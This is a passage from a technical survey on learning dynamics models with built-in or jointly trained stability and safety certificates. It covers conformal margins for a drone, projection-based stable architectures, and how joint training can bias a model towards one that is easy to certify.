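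A guarantee for a whole 150-second flight, which has 15,000 steps, would need far rarer misses. If one simply adds up the probabilities of a miss at each step, a 99% chance of no misses requires a rate of one in 1.5 million steps. The drone calculates its margin from the last 120 samples, which cannot support a rate below one in 121 even if all have equal weight. A miss is dangerous only if the error also pushes the drone towards the obstacle while the filter has no margin to spare.

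The method needs the true error of the residual at past samples, which no sensor measures. Pan and colleagues estimate it by differencing successive states and subtracting the nominal model's prediction. The interval is only as reliable as this estimate, which they had to smooth with a Kalman filter on the drone.

An interval can also be derived from errors in the predicted state, without differencing. This requires Lipschitz constants for the real residual, the learned residual and both trajectories. If the predicted and real states stay within q of each other and the residual error changes at a rate of at most R, then the residual error is at most R/2 + (K + 2)q, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the learned residual.

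The proof compares predictions one second apart, but the algorithm uses errors over single steps of 0.01 seconds. A constant error of c in the acceleration shifts the predicted velocity by only 0.01c in one step. If R and K are close to zero, the formula gives 0.02c, a fiftieth of the true error. In the simulations the term R/2 was large, so the margin was very cautious. With a single obstacle, the robot stayed 1.1 to 2.6 metres away on average, compared with 0.05 to 0.36 metres when it used the interval from differencing.

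With the differencing method, the real error was within the margin 57 to 82% of the time in simulation, against a target of 60%. Coverage started below the target and reached it after about ten seconds of data. The filter kept h at or above zero in all of these simulations, which included ten trials for each setting.

The physical drone flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s, with a required distance of one metre from the centre of each. The table shows averages over five trials.

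| Filter | Distance from the safety boundary | Time with h below zero |
|---|---|---|
| robust, without learning | 0.27 m | 0.06% |
| learned in flight, from 500 samples on | 0.18 m | 1.43% |
| learned in flight, from 2,400 samples on | 0.16 m | 0.38% |
| trained before the flight, first stage | 0.14 m | 0.41% |
| trained before the flight, second stage | 0.12 m | 1.38% |

Two older adaptive filters, which need a formula for the disturbance, were unsafe 53% of the time. The learned filters did far better. They let the drone fly closer to the boundary than the robust filter did, but it also spent at least six times as long past the boundary. The largest violations came from the network that began learning after 500 samples, about four seconds of data. Its lowest h averaged -0.23, which puts the drone 12 centimetres inside the one-metre limit.

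## Dynamics models built to be stable or safe

Training enforces the certificate conditions only approximately and only at sampled states, so engineers need a verifier to check the model. They can instead build the certificate into the model's architecture, so that the conditions hold at every state for any weights. The model then needs no verification, but engineers still need to bound its error relative to the real system.

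It is hard to find a Lyapunov function for given dynamics but easy to change the dynamics to suit a given function. In *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, Manek and Kolter (2020) therefore train a dynamics network and a Lyapunov network V together, and correct the dynamics wherever V would not decrease fast enough.

### The smallest correction

Let f_nom be an ordinary network that predicts x' from x, with no control input for now, and let V be zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The finished model f_hat should satisfy

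∇V(x) · f_hat(x) ≤ -αV(x)

for some constant α > 0, and otherwise stay as close to f_nom as possible. Where f_nom already satisfies the inequality, f_hat equals f_nom. Elsewhere the rate of V is too high by the excess s(x) = ∇V(x) · f_nom(x) + αV(x). Motion at right angles to ∇V does not change V, so the shortest correction points along -∇V. Subtracting c∇V from the motion lowers the rate of V by c|∇V|², so c must be s/|∇V|². The model is therefore

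f_hat(x) = f_nom(x) - ∇V(x) · max(0, s(x)) / |∇V(x)|².

A safety filter with one constraint does the same calculation, but it corrects the input instead of the predicted motion.

Suppose V = x₁² + x₂², α = 1, and f_nom predicts the motion (1, 2) at the state (1, 0). The gradient of V there is (2, 0), so V would rise at a rate of 2, but it has to fall at a rate of 1. To remove the excess of 3, the model subtracts a correction of (1.5, 0) and predicts (-0.5, 2), which leaves the sideways speed of 2 unchanged. In the running example without input, f_nom = 0.5x and V = x² give f_hat = -0.5x, so this V turns a drift away from the target into a drift towards it, regardless of the data.

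Gradient descent can train f_nom and V together through the formula, using only the prediction error of f_hat as the loss. Since V falls at a rate of at least αV, the distance to the target is at most a constant times e^(-αt/2) if V also lies between two positive multiples of |x|². This bound holds even for untrained networks. Manek and Kolter show that with random weights, the corrected model settles even though f_nom alone does not.

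### Why V needs a special shape

The formula divides by |∇V|². If the gradient is zero at a point other than the target, V cannot fall in any direction there, so no motion satisfies the condition. Near such a point the correction becomes very large. For example, if V = 1, |∇V| = 0.01 and f_nom predicts no motion, the model has to move at a speed of 100.

Manek and Kolter avoid flat points by making V convex, because a strictly convex function has at most one. They build V from an input-convex neural network g, a type of network that Amos, Xu and Kolter introduced in 2017. Each layer of g adds up three things: non-negative multiples of the previous layer's outputs, a linear function of x whose weights can have any sign, and a constant. It then applies an activation function that is convex and never decreases. Each of these operations preserves convexity. The Lyapunov function is

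V(x) = σ(g(x) - g(0)) + ε_pd|x|²,

where ε_pd is a small positive constant and σ is a ReLU with a rounded corner. The subtraction makes V zero at the target, and the quadratic term makes it positive and strictly convex elsewhere. The rounded corner gives V a continuous gradient.

Having no flat point except the target isn't an extra restriction, because V can't decrease at a flat point. Convexity does exclude some stable systems. Suppose a trajectory passes through (2, 0), (2, 1), (3, 0) and (2, -1), in that order, and then goes to the target at (0, 0). V must fall along the way, so it must be higher at (2, 0) than at (2, 1) and (2, -1). But (2, 0) is the midpoint of those two states, and a convex function is never higher at a midpoint than at both ends, so no convex V can certify a system with this trajectory.

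To allow nonconvex sublevel sets, Manek and Kolter optionally apply an invertible function F to the state before g. Their theorem also covers this version, but their formula leaves the quadratic term outside F. At some state, the warped part of V may decrease in the direction pointing directly away from the target while the quadratic term increases, and the two gradients can then cancel. Replacing |x|² with |F(x) - F(0)|² would fix this if F also has an invertible derivative everywhere.

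The guarantee itself imposes two other restrictions. First, the model has exactly one equilibrium, whereas a damped pendulum has one hanging down and another standing upright. The model must therefore move at the upright position, where the real rate of change is zero. Second, the model must converge at a minimum speed. With α = 1, distances have to shrink at a long-run rate of at least 0.5, so the model cannot represent x' = -0.1x. No positive α fits x' = -x³ exactly, because that system converges more slowly than any exponential. With V = x², however, the resulting error near the target is at most 0.14 for α = 1 and 0.00014 for α = 0.01.

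### Pendulums and video textures

Manek and Kolter tested the model on simulated damped pendulums with up to eight links, training it on states and their exact rates of change. An eight-link pendulum has 16 state variables, more than any system described earlier that has a verified certificate with a known training time. They compared the model with an ordinary network over about 1,000 time steps. Both models' errors grew at first, but the stable model's error later shrank while the ordinary network's continued to grow.

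The late improvement comes partly from the model's design. If the pendulum comes to rest hanging down and the model's target is that same state, the error must go to zero, however inaccurate the model was earlier. The early part of the trajectory is a better test of the fitted dynamics, and there the paper describes rising errors for both models.

In a second experiment, the state was a 320-number code for a video frame. A separate network translated frames into codes and back, and the stable model predicted how the code changed. Without the stability constraint, the predictions quickly diverged and produced a static image, while the constrained model kept producing realistic frames over long periods. The constrained model must also eventually freeze the video as it converges to a single code, so the result probably depends on slow convergence.

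### Systems with a control input

If the same correction is applied separately to every input, the model cannot help anyone choose an input. Min, Richards and Azizan (2023) point out in *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* that the model would then be stable under any input at all. In the running example, with f_nom = 0.5x + u, V = x² and α = 1, f_nom satisfies the condition for positive x only if u is at most -x. For every larger input, the corrected model predicts -0.5x. At x = 1, an input of u = 1 moves the real state outwards at 1.5, but the model predicts that the state moves inwards at 0.5.

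Min and colleagues train a controller π together with the model. They calculate the correction once per state, at the controller's input, and subtract the same vector for every input:

f_hat(x, u) = f_nom(x, u) - ∇V(x) · max(0, ∇V(x) · f_nom(x, π(x)) + αV(x)) / |∇V(x)|².

The model satisfies the decrease condition when u = π(x). For other inputs, it can predict that V rises, and changing the input has the same predicted effect as in f_nom. The formula does not require the dynamics to be linear in u.

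The loss is the squared prediction error over the data, with up to twice the weight on samples whose input is close to the controller's. It has no stability term, but it also trains the controller. In the running example, let the controller be u = -kx, and keep V = x² and α = 1. Whatever f_nom predicts, the condition limits the model's drift to (k - 0.5)x. The drift in the data is 0.5x, so the prediction error can vanish only if k is at least 1. Training raises k until the correction no longer distorts the model. Raising k further would not reduce the loss, because the loss does not measure how well the controller performs. Min and colleagues list such a measure as future work.

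A hyperbolic tangent keeps the controller's output within the actuator limits. Subtracting a constant from f_nom makes the target an equilibrium under the controller. V is an ordinary network instead of a convex one, so it can certify hooked trajectories too, but it may have flat points, where ∇V is zero. To avoid dividing by zero, Min and colleagues replace |∇V|² in the denominator with 0.001 wherever it is smaller than that.

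This last choice weakens the guarantee, because the correction is too small to restore the condition where |∇V|² is below 0.001. They argue that flat points cannot remain after training because V decreases everywhere, but the modified formula does not ensure that decrease. In most cases they saw no flat points away from the target. With ε_pd = 0.5, the quadratic term alone gives |∇V|² below 0.001 within about 0.03 of the target. A verifier would therefore still have to check that the gradient is large enough outside a small ball around the target, which is simpler than checking the full Lyapunov condition.

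They tested the method on three simulated systems, each with two state variables and one input, using 100,000 uniformly random samples per system.

| System | Range of each state variable | Input limit | Outcome in the plotted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | -1.3 to 1.3 | 5 | real and learned systems both reach the target, on slightly different paths |
| Inverted pendulum | -4 to 4 | 5 | similar motion overall, but quite different speeds of convergence |
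| Bicycle following a circle | -0.8 to 0.8 | 0.4π (72° of steering) | real and learned systems both reach the target on similar paths |

The bicycle tests the general form of the model because the bicycle's equations contain the tangent of the steering angle. On the pendulum, small model errors near zero angular velocity mattered because the real state moves slowly there. Min and colleagues suggest building into the model the fact that velocity is the derivative of position. They describe the oscillator as already stable without control, but the target is unstable under the equation they print, so the controller did more than they say. They show plots of a handful of trajectories per system and report no failure rates or comparisons with other methods.

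### When the real system follows

Min and colleagues also prove a condition under which the controller works on the real system. With the data-density argument of Zhou and colleagues, the model error along the controller's inputs is at most (K_f + K_model)ρ + e, where ρ only has to cover the pairs (x, π(x)). Outside a ball of radius r around the target, V is at least ε_pd r², so it falls along the model at a rate of at least αε_pd r². Let M_r be the largest length of ∇V outside the ball. By the robust decrease condition, the real system reaches the ball if

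(K_f + K_model)ρ + e < αε_pd r² / M_r.

For α = 1, ε_pd = 0.5, r = 0.1 and an illustrative M_r of 5, the right side is 0.001. The pendulum in their tests has the same equation and parameters as Zhou and colleagues' pendulum, so K_f is again about 33.2. If K_model is no larger and the model fits every sample exactly, the condition requires a ρ below 0.000015. A regular grid of 100,000 points over the pendulum's states and inputs has a ρ of about 0.16, more than 10,000 times too large. Even for a ball of radius 1, with the same M_r, the samples would have to be about 100 times closer together than in this grid. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the learned controller worked on the real equations in the experiments.

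The theorem guarantees that the state reaches the ball but not that it stays there. It also tacitly assumes that trajectories remain in the sampled region. Sublevel sets can fix both gaps, as they do for other certificates.

When the input enters linearly, Min and colleagues suggest that the controller, instead of being a network, can simply pick the corner of the allowed input set at which the model's V falls fastest. This controller switches abruptly between full power in opposite directions, so the usual theorems, which assume Lipschitz dynamics, do not apply directly.

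### Cycles and other invariant sets

A model that must converge to a point cannot represent a beating heart or a walking robot, which settles into a cycle. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) extends Manek and Kolter's projection to sets. Its Lyapunov function V depends on the difference between a state and the nearest point of the set, and is zero on the set. The method applies Manek and Kolter's correction outside the set and a further correction on the set to keep trajectories from leaving it.

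The shape of a real cycle is rarely known in advance. Takeishi and Kawahara therefore make a simple shape such as a circle attractive in transformed coordinates z = φ(x), where φ is an invertible network trained so that its inverse maps the circle to the observed cycle. If φ and its inverse are continuous, the learned cycle is always a single closed loop. The centre of the circle needs separate treatment because it is equally near to all points of the circle, so V has no gradient there. Any model of a cycle in the plane has such an exceptional point, since every cycle encloses an equilibrium.

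Takeishi and Kawahara's published formula makes a mistake in converting velocities from z to x. It applies the inverse of φ to the velocity in z, but should multiply that velocity by the inverse of φ's derivative. With φ(x) = x + 1 and the stable system z' = -z, the equilibrium z = 0 corresponds to x = -1, but the formula gives x' = -x - 2, which settles at x = -2. The guarantee holds in the transformed coordinates, but it holds for the original state only if φ leaves the state unchanged. The paper states the result for x as a corollary without a proof.

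This affects the two most interesting experiments. One fits the Van der Pol oscillator, here without control, from 400 states on a grid. The learned motion resembled the real one even outside the sampled area, and long-term errors were much lower than for a model without the constraint. The other predicts the swirling wake behind a cylinder. The training data were 600 snapshots from before the flow had reached its regular oscillation, each reduced from 89,351 numbers to 26. The model with a built-in cycle still predicted a plausible oscillation, slightly out of phase. A model without the constraint failed, and so did one that had to converge to a point. These results show that building the cycle into the model helps prediction, but there is no proof about the flow itself.

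### Models that cannot leave a safe set

For safety the design has to guarantee the barrier condition instead of convergence. With α(h) = γh, the smallest correction is

f_hat(x) = f_nom(x) + ∇h(x) · max(0, -γh(x) - ∇h(x) · f_nom(x)) / |∇h(x)|².

In the running example without input, with h = 1 - x² and γ = 1, the model's outward speed is 0.225 at x = 0.8 and zero at x = 1. The safety filter permits the same speeds at these states.

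The shape of h matters less than the shape of V did. At a flat point inside the safe set, such as x = 0 in the example, the condition becomes 0 ≥ -γh. This holds because h is positive, so the formula needs no correction there. Only flat points on the boundary cause problems, so the safe set can have any shape with a smooth boundary, including one with holes for obstacles.

Takeishi and Kawahara also cover this case, but they correct the motion only on the boundary, where h is zero, or in practice within a tiny distance of it. The predicted velocity therefore jumps there, whereas the condition with γh slows the state gradually as it approaches the boundary.

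Chaotic systems neither settle nor repeat, but a model of one can still be designed so that its trajectories stay bounded. *ECO* (2025) learns a quadratic energy function along with the dynamics, and a projection layer changes the predicted next state only if its energy is above a limit. The limit depends on the current state in a way that ensures this boundedness. The guarantee is weaker than convergence, but a chaotic system can satisfy it.

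### Discrete time and random noise

In discrete time the decrease condition becomes V(x_next) ≤ βV(x) for some β below 1. It contains no gradient, so the projection formula does not carry over. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics*, shrink the predicted state towards the target instead. If V is convex, multiplying the prediction by

βV(x) / V(f_nom(x))

is always enough when the prediction violates the condition. For f_nom = 1.2x, V = x² and β = 0.9, the factor is 0.625 and the model predicts 0.75x. This overcorrects, because 0.949x would already have satisfied the condition.

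Their alternative method uses a mixture of Newton's method and bisection to find the factor at which V(x_next) equals βV(x) exactly. V no longer has to be convex, but it must increase along every straight line outwards from the target. This still excludes the hooked trajectory, which goes from (2, 0) to (3, 0), because V would have to be lower at (3, 0) even though that point is further out on the same line.

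In one experiment, two models with a convex V strayed from the true path of a system with two state variables, while the version with a search followed it more accurately. The function that Lawrence and colleagues cite from the literature in support of the system's stability, x² + 0.5y² + 1 - cos x, is convex, so the comparison does not prove that the system lacks a convex Lyapunov function. The overcorrection may explain part of the difference.

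They also model random systems, using a network that predicts the probability distribution of the next state as a mixture of Gaussians. The design makes the mean converge and requires the spread to shrink in proportion to V at the mean. The model therefore cannot represent a system with constant noise, such as a drone in gusty wind, because such a system never settles.

The condition on the mean has to compare each mean with the previous one. During training on pairs of successive states, the previous mean is unknown, so Lawrence and colleagues use the measured state instead. They warn that the same substitution may not ensure stability over a whole simulated trajectory. For example, suppose the mean is 0.9 times the current state and the standard deviation is 0.5 times the mean. The expected square of the next state is then 0.81 × 1.25 ≈ 1.01 times the current square, so the expected square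 grows from step to step even though each mean is closer to zero than the current state.

### Which systems fit which design

*Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (2026) distinguishes projection from designs that build in an energy-based or stable linear structure. One energy-based form is

f_hat(x) = (J(x) - R(x)) ∇V(x),

where the networks J and R output matrices. J is antisymmetric, so it moves the state along the level sets of V, and R is positive definite, so it moves the state downhill. There is no division by |∇V|². At a second flat point of V, the model simply has a second equilibrium, which a damped pendulum needs. Away from flat points, this form can represent any motion that makes V fall. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) likewise presents a construction from a constrained matrix-valued network next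 to the projection.

| Design | Built-in property | Systems it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|
| projection, convex V | convergence to one point from everywhere, at a minimum speed | several equilibria, cycles, hooked trajectories, slow convergence |
| projection at the learned controller, unrestricted V | convergence under that controller, where ∇V is not too small | systems that no controller within the limits can stabilise |
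| shrinking the next state, V found by search | convergence to one point in discrete time | trajectories that later move further out on the same line |
| shrinking mean and spread | convergence of a random system | noise that persists at the target |
| projection towards a set | convergence to the set, in transformed coordinates | sets that φ cannot bend the chosen shape into |
| barrier projection | trajectories never leave the set h ≥ 0 | trajectories that do leave it |
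| energy limit | bounded trajectories | trajectories that grow without limit |

Each restriction helps when the engineer knows that the real system satisfies it, because the model then needs less data to extrapolate sensibly. If the system does not satisfy it, the restriction makes the model inaccurate.

### Readable formulas, with conditions at the data only

A stable model can also be an explicit formula instead of a neural network. *Learning interpretable and stable dynamical models via mixed-integer Lyapunov-constrained optimization* (Li and Mitrai, 2026) writes both the dynamics and V as weighted sums of terms from a list, such as x₁, x₂² or sin x₁. A binary variable for each term records whether the formula uses it, so the engineer can limit the number of terms. A mixed-integer program minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for each term used, subject to the Lyapunov conditions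 at every data point. The problem is non-convex because these conditions multiply the coefficients of V by those of the dynamics, but a commercial solver can find the global optimum for small cases.

The program recovered the exact equations of a damped pendulum in 2.7 seconds from one noise-free trajectory of 400 points. It also found the pendulum's energy as V, which needs three terms. When V was limited to two terms, the program returned the wrong equations of motion even though the data had no noise, and with one term it found no solution.

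Li and Mitrai then added noise to a trajectory of a cubic oscillator with two state variables and compared their program with two established methods that ignore stability. Their program had lower errors at every noise level, by up to a factor of 100. At a noise level of 0.03, only their program found the correct terms. At 0.05, it found five of the six.

Li and Mitrai's conditions hold at the data points, as in ordinary training, so the model is not stable by design, and they note that it may be unstable elsewhere. But the model and V are short formulas, so a global optimiser can check the conditions over the whole region afterwards, which is much easier than verifying a deep network.

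### When the learned system is a plan

In robotics, the learned equation x' = f_hat(x) is sometimes a motion plan rather than a model of an existing machine. The plan assigns a desired velocity to every position of the robot's hand. In *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025) learn such a plan from a few demonstrations, together with a Lyapunov function for reaching the goal and a barrier function for avoiding fixed obstacles. If a demonstration passes through an obstacle, the barrier constraint should change the learned motion. In a dynamics model, the same change would be an error because the model would misrepresent the real system.

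Binny and colleagues penalise violations of the conditions instead of building the conditions into the networks. They add counterexamples found by random sampling, then test the result with conformal prediction. The test supports statements such as "with 99% confidence, at least 99% of the states in the workspace satisfy all conditions". Their two-dimensional workspace has an area of 4, so the remaining 1% could be a 0.2 by 0.2 patch on the edge of the safe set, which could let trajectories into an obstacle. The guarantee is also local, and the region from which the plan reaches the goal is unknown.

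They compared the method with the earlier ABC-DS, which uses polynomials and sums of squares, on eight handwritten shapes with five demonstrations each. ABC-DS gave no satisfactory result on two shapes, consistent with their observation that it fails when the demonstrations are unsafe. The new method had a lower mean squared error on four of the other six. In this comparison, ABC-DS had to approximate the starting regions and obstacles by ellipses, and it always stopped at its iteration limit. On four shapes with the obstacles from the original ABC-DS paper, each method did better on two. The neural method allows more flexible shapes but lacks ABC-DS's absolute guarantee of convergence from every state.

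In the experiments, a Franka robot arm drew the shapes using separate controllers to follow the plan. The certificates apply to the plan, so they hold for the arm only as far as it tracks the planned velocity. A bound on the tracking error could serve as ε in the robust conditions, with the plan in place of the model. This bound is easier to obtain than a bound on model error for an unknown machine, because the engineer can directly measure the difference between the planned and actual velocity. But it too must hold at every state where the certificate is used.

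## How joint training can favour a model that is easy to certify

Joint training fits the dynamics model, the controller and the certificate with one loss. Engineers choose it partly because a model fitted alone may have no certificate, and Min and colleagues call the search for a Lyapunov function for such a model difficult, if not infeasible. But joint training can also end with a valid certificate for a wrong model:

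1. The loss is the prediction error plus a penalty for violating the certificate conditions.
2. The Lie derivative contains V, the controller and the model, so gradient descent can reduce a violation by changing any of them.
3. Changing the model raises the prediction error only where there are data. Where data are sparse, the change costs almost nothing.
4. Training can therefore end with a model that meets the conditions only because its dynamics are wrong. The verifier checks the model alone, so it accepts the certificate.

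Measurements are usually sparse compared with the states where the certificate conditions are imposed, because the conditions need no measurements and engineers can impose them at as many states as they like. In *Learning Stabilizable Nonlinear Dynamics with Contraction-Based Regularization*, Singh, Richards and colleagues (2019) fitted a model of a quadrotor to as few as 100 measurements while imposing stability conditions at 2,426 states, about 96% of which had no measurement.

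A similar distortion occurs in reinforcement learning, where some methods adjust the dynamics model to improve the controller's task score. Singh and colleagues note that such a model can differ greatly from the robot's dynamics and still give a better controller than the true dynamics would. The task score can be measured on the real robot, but joint training computes the certificate violation on the model, so a low violation is no evidence that the controller works on the robot.

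### A controller that is too weak

Suppose the real slope in the running example is 1.2, so the real system is x' = 1.2x + u. The controller is u = -kx, and the gain k cannot exceed 1. Even with k = 1, the real closed loop is x' = 0.2x, so the state's distance from the target doubles about every 3.5 time units.

The engineer trains a model x' = ax + u and requires the distance to the target to shrink at a rate of at least 0.1. At full gain, the model's closed loop is (a - 1)x, so the requirement is a ≤ 0.9. Regression on exact data alone would return 1.2. With the requirement as a hard constraint, the fit returns 0.9, the closest permitted value. With a squared penalty of weight λ, the loss is proportional to

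(a - 1.2)² + λ max(0, a - 0.9)²,

and its minimum is at

a = (1.2 + 0.9λ) / (1 + λ).

At λ = 1 the slope is 1.05, and the model's state still moves away from the target. Above λ = 2 the slope is below 1, so the model converges, and a verifier that checks only whether V decreases will accept it. The slope never quite reaches 0.9, so a verifier that checks for the full rate of 0.1 would still reject it.

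A penalty on the violation itself, as in the loss of Chang and colleagues, has a stronger effect. With V = x², the model violates the requirement by 2(a - 0.9)x², and its squared prediction error is (a - 1.2)²x². If the penalty has weight λ, the best slope is 1.2 - λ until it reaches 0.9, so a weight of 0.3 has the same effect as the hard constraint. The verifier then correctly proves that the model with slope 0.9 converges at a rate of 0.1, while the real state moves away from the origin at a rate of 0.2.

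With dense data the engineer would probably notice, because the model mispredicts every sample by 0.3|x| and the training loss stays well above the noise. Now suppose that the real coefficient is 0.5 near the target, where most of the recordings lie, and 1.2 near the ends of the interval. A flexible network can learn a different coefficient at each state. If the data near the ends are a hundred times sparser than the states where the loss checks the certificate, the squared penalty there acts as if its weight were 100λ. A weight of 0.1, which would lower the learned coefficient only to 1.17 if both were equally dense, lowers it to 0.93. The model then converges everywhere, and the verifier accepts it. The error barely shows in held-out data from the same recordings. If 1% of the held-out states lie near the ends, it adds less than 0.0008 to the mean squared error.

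If the gain could rise to 1.3, the two parts of the loss would not conflict, because both are zero at a = 1.2 and k = 1.3. Even then, training can stop too early. Under a heavy penalty and equal learning rates, the first gradient steps lower a and raise k by equal amounts. Starting from a = 1.2 and k = 1, the model first meets the requirement at about a = 1.05 and k = 1.15, where the real state still moves outwards at 0.05x. Further training would bring a back to 1.2 and raise k with it, but a counterexample loop that stops as soon as the checker finds no violation would keep the earlier values.

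### What a robust check would catch

The model with slope 0.9 fails the robust Lyapunov condition. With V = x², V falls along the model at a rate of 0.2x². The model error is 0.3|x| and the gradient of V has length 2|x|, so the error term is 0.6x². The sum, -0.2x² + 0.6x² = 0.4x², is positive. In this case it equals the rate at which V rises along the real system, because the error points directly outwards.

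Distorting the model further does not help. A model with slope a tolerates errors of up to (1 - a)|x|, but its actual error is (1.2 - a)|x|, which is larger by 0.2|x|. Training for faster decay lowers a, which increases the margin and the error equally. More generally, if ε is a true bound on the final model's error, distorting the model can make a proof fail but cannot lead to a proof of a false claim.

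The protection depends on the accuracy of ε. If the engineer estimates ε from data with the same gaps as the training data, the estimate can be close to zero even though the model is wrong near the ends of the interval. An ε measured before joint training does not apply to the resulting model.

### When the requirement is true

The argument for joint training is that the real system may satisfy the certificate conditions, in which case imposing them makes up for missing data. Suppose the real slope is 0.8 and a fit to noisy data gives a = 1.1. Constraining the fit to a ≤ 0.9 gives 0.9 instead, which reduces the error from 0.3 to 0.1. If the real slope is 1.2 and the unconstrained fit is again 1.1, the same constraint increases the error from 0.1 to 0.3.

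The helpful case extends to any number of state variables. For a fixed V and controller, the decrease condition at each state restricts the predicted motion to one side of a plane. If the real motion lies on that side, moving a prediction that violates the condition to the nearest permitted point always brings it closer to the real motion.

The argument requires the real system to satisfy the condition with that particular V, not just with some V. Li and Mitrai found with the damped pendulum that a V with too few terms can bias the model even when the real system is stable.

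Singh and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence in favour. Their certificate proves contraction, which means that neighbouring trajectories converge under a suitable controller. Instead of V, it uses a state-dependent matrix that measures the distance between neighbouring trajectories. If such a certificate exists, some controller can return the system to any trajectory that the model can produce. Singh and colleagues alternate between fitting the model with the certificate fixed and fitting the certificate with the model fixed. Both are weighted sums of fixed random functions, not neural networks.

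They compared three models of a simulated planar quadrotor, which has six state variables and is known to satisfy the stability constraint. One model was trained with plain regression on the drift, one with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and one with the stability constraint. From each of 120 starting states, they used the learned model to plan a flight to a hover and compute a tracking controller. The table gives the average error in the predicted rate of change on 2,000 held-out samples.

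| Training measurements | Plain regression | Ridge regression | Stability constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.380 | 0.342 |
| 250 | 0.088 | 0.243 | 0.223 |
| 500 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 0.178 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.146 | 0.138 |

With 100 measurements, plain and ridge regression produced many unstable flights, while every flight based on the constrained model stayed within a bounded distance of its plan. The constrained model also had smaller tracking errors at the other three sample sizes. But its held-out error at 100 measurements was almost five times that of plain regression. An engineer who chose the model with the lowest held-out error would have picked plain regression, which produced unstable flights at three of the four sample sizes.

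The higher held-out error may come from the weight penalty rather than the constraint. Singh and colleagues start the weights at zero and penalise changes to them, which has an effect similar to ridge regression, and ridge regression alone has about the same error. Their flight comparison with ridge regression is limited, though, because they tested only one ridge strength, and the ridge model might have flown better with a weaker penalty.

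They also tested the method on a real quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane, without knowing in advance whether the constraint held for it. They trained the models on 150 measurements from circles and low swoops, then flew a figure of eight. The quadrotor crashed every time with the ridge model, whereas with the constrained model it grazed the floor once but kept its tracking error bounded. They did not fly the plain regression model, so the experiment shows only that the constraint beat ridge regression with a fixed penalty.

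Li and Mitrai measured prediction more directly in their cubic oscillator experiment, calculating the error against the true equations on a grid of states, including states that their single training trajectory never visited. One of the two competing methods solves almost the same optimisation problem without the Lyapunov conditions, so their program's much lower error comes largely from those conditions. Manek and Kolter's pendulum results also suggest that a stability constraint can reduce prediction error.

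The simulated quadrotor and the oscillator both satisfy the constraints imposed on them, so these experiments show only how much a constraint helps when it is true. Singh and colleagues warn of "adverse bias effects" if the real system is not stabilisable throughout the region. Partly for that reason, they impose the conditions only at sampled states, and their simulated models violate the conditions at about 1% of held-out states.

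Theory does not yet settle how large the bias can be. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020) lists error bounds for jointly learning unknown dynamics and a certificate as an open question, but notes that the approach works in practice. The later theorem of Min and colleagues applies to the real system only if the model error is already small.

### Ways to limit the bias

The simplest remedy is to fit the model first and freeze it. In the example with real slope 1.2, the model then keeps that slope, and the counterexample loop never finishes because no certificate exists at a gain of 1. This failure is useful because it reveals the weak actuator. However, a small fitting error can make a stabilisable system look impossible to certify. If the real slope is 0.95 and the fitted one is 1.05, a gain of 1 stabilises the real system but not the model.

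Zhou and colleagues obtained their valid certificates in this order, but they sampled the dynamics so densely that joint training could have done little to distort the model. They did not run joint training for comparison, so their results do not show how much freezing helped.

Fitting the model first does not protect it if later training can still change it. Binny and colleagues fit their motion plan to the demonstrations, then adjust it together with both certificates. They report that the initial fit determines the overall performance and that the method is sensitive to the weights in the loss. Their loss also rewards satisfying the conditions by a wider margin, so training shifts the learned motion even after no violations remain. In the running example, with a real slope of 0.5, V = x² and a reward of 0.01 per unit of margin, the fitted slope would be 0.49. Such shifts are acceptable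 in a motion plan but not in a dynamics model, which should match the real system.

Training the two networks alternately can also favour a model that is easy to certify. *LILAD* (2025) trains V while the model is frozen, then trains the model while V is frozen. The model's loss in the second stage includes a penalty for violating the Lyapunov condition, so training can reduce violations by changing the model.

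Blocking the certificate's gradient removes its influence on the model while letting the model keep learning from new data, which freezing the model would prevent. This is not enough when the model projects its predictions onto the Lyapunov condition, because the certificate is then part of the prediction formula. With a gain of 1 and a required rate of 0.1, for example, a projected model has a slope of at most 0.9 whatever the underlying network predicts. Any conflict between the data and the condition then appears only as a prediction error that training cannot remove.

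Min and colleagues use such a projection and give more weight to samples whose input is close to the controller's. For an input limit of 5, the weight is 2 when the inputs are equal, 1.37 when they differ by 1 and 1.02 when they differ by 2. They intend the weighting to make the model more accurate along the controller's trajectories and to steer the controller towards inputs where the model is accurate. They report no run without the weighting, so its effect is unknown. Doubling the weight of the data in the sparse example would raise the fitted slope only from 0.93 to 0.95, and the verifier would still accept the model, because the weighting has no effect where there are no data.

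New measurements under the finished controller are more informative. In the example, a single measurement at x = 0.9 would show the state moving outwards at 0.18 where the model predicts inward motion. On a real machine, the engineer needs a way to stop this experiment safely, because the controller may be unstable where the data were missing. The engineer can also use these measurements to estimate ε, provided that no network trained on them and the model does not change afterwards.

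Singh and colleagues treat the certificate from joint training as a tool for fitting the model, not as a proof. They suggest computing a new certificate once the model is fixed. This gives a better certificate, but it does not correct any bias the model has already acquired.

An engineer can also fit a second model to the same data without the certificate and compare the two. If the constrained model is clearly worse on held-out data, the constraint may be false. The second model should have the same ordinary regularisation as the first, because otherwise the comparison can mislead. In the quadrotor results, the constraint is true, but the constrained model looks badly biased compared with plain regression. The difference almost disappears when the comparison is with ridge regression. Where the two models disagree and there are no data nearby, the proof depends on the constraint rather than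 on measurements, so those are the states to measure next.

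## What a verified certificate says about the real system

An engineer with a verified certificate usually wants to conclude that the machine itself is stable or safe. That conclusion needs six premises:

1. The verifier's answer is correct.
2. The inequality it checked implies the property that the engineer wants.
3. The real system differs from the model by at most ε at every state and input that occurs.
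4. The model's state contains everything that affects the motion.
5. The sensors report that state accurately.
6. The machine runs the controller that the verifier checked.

Premises 1 and 2 give a theorem about the model. The other four relate the model to the real system, and a verifier given only the networks cannot check them.

### From the proof to the property

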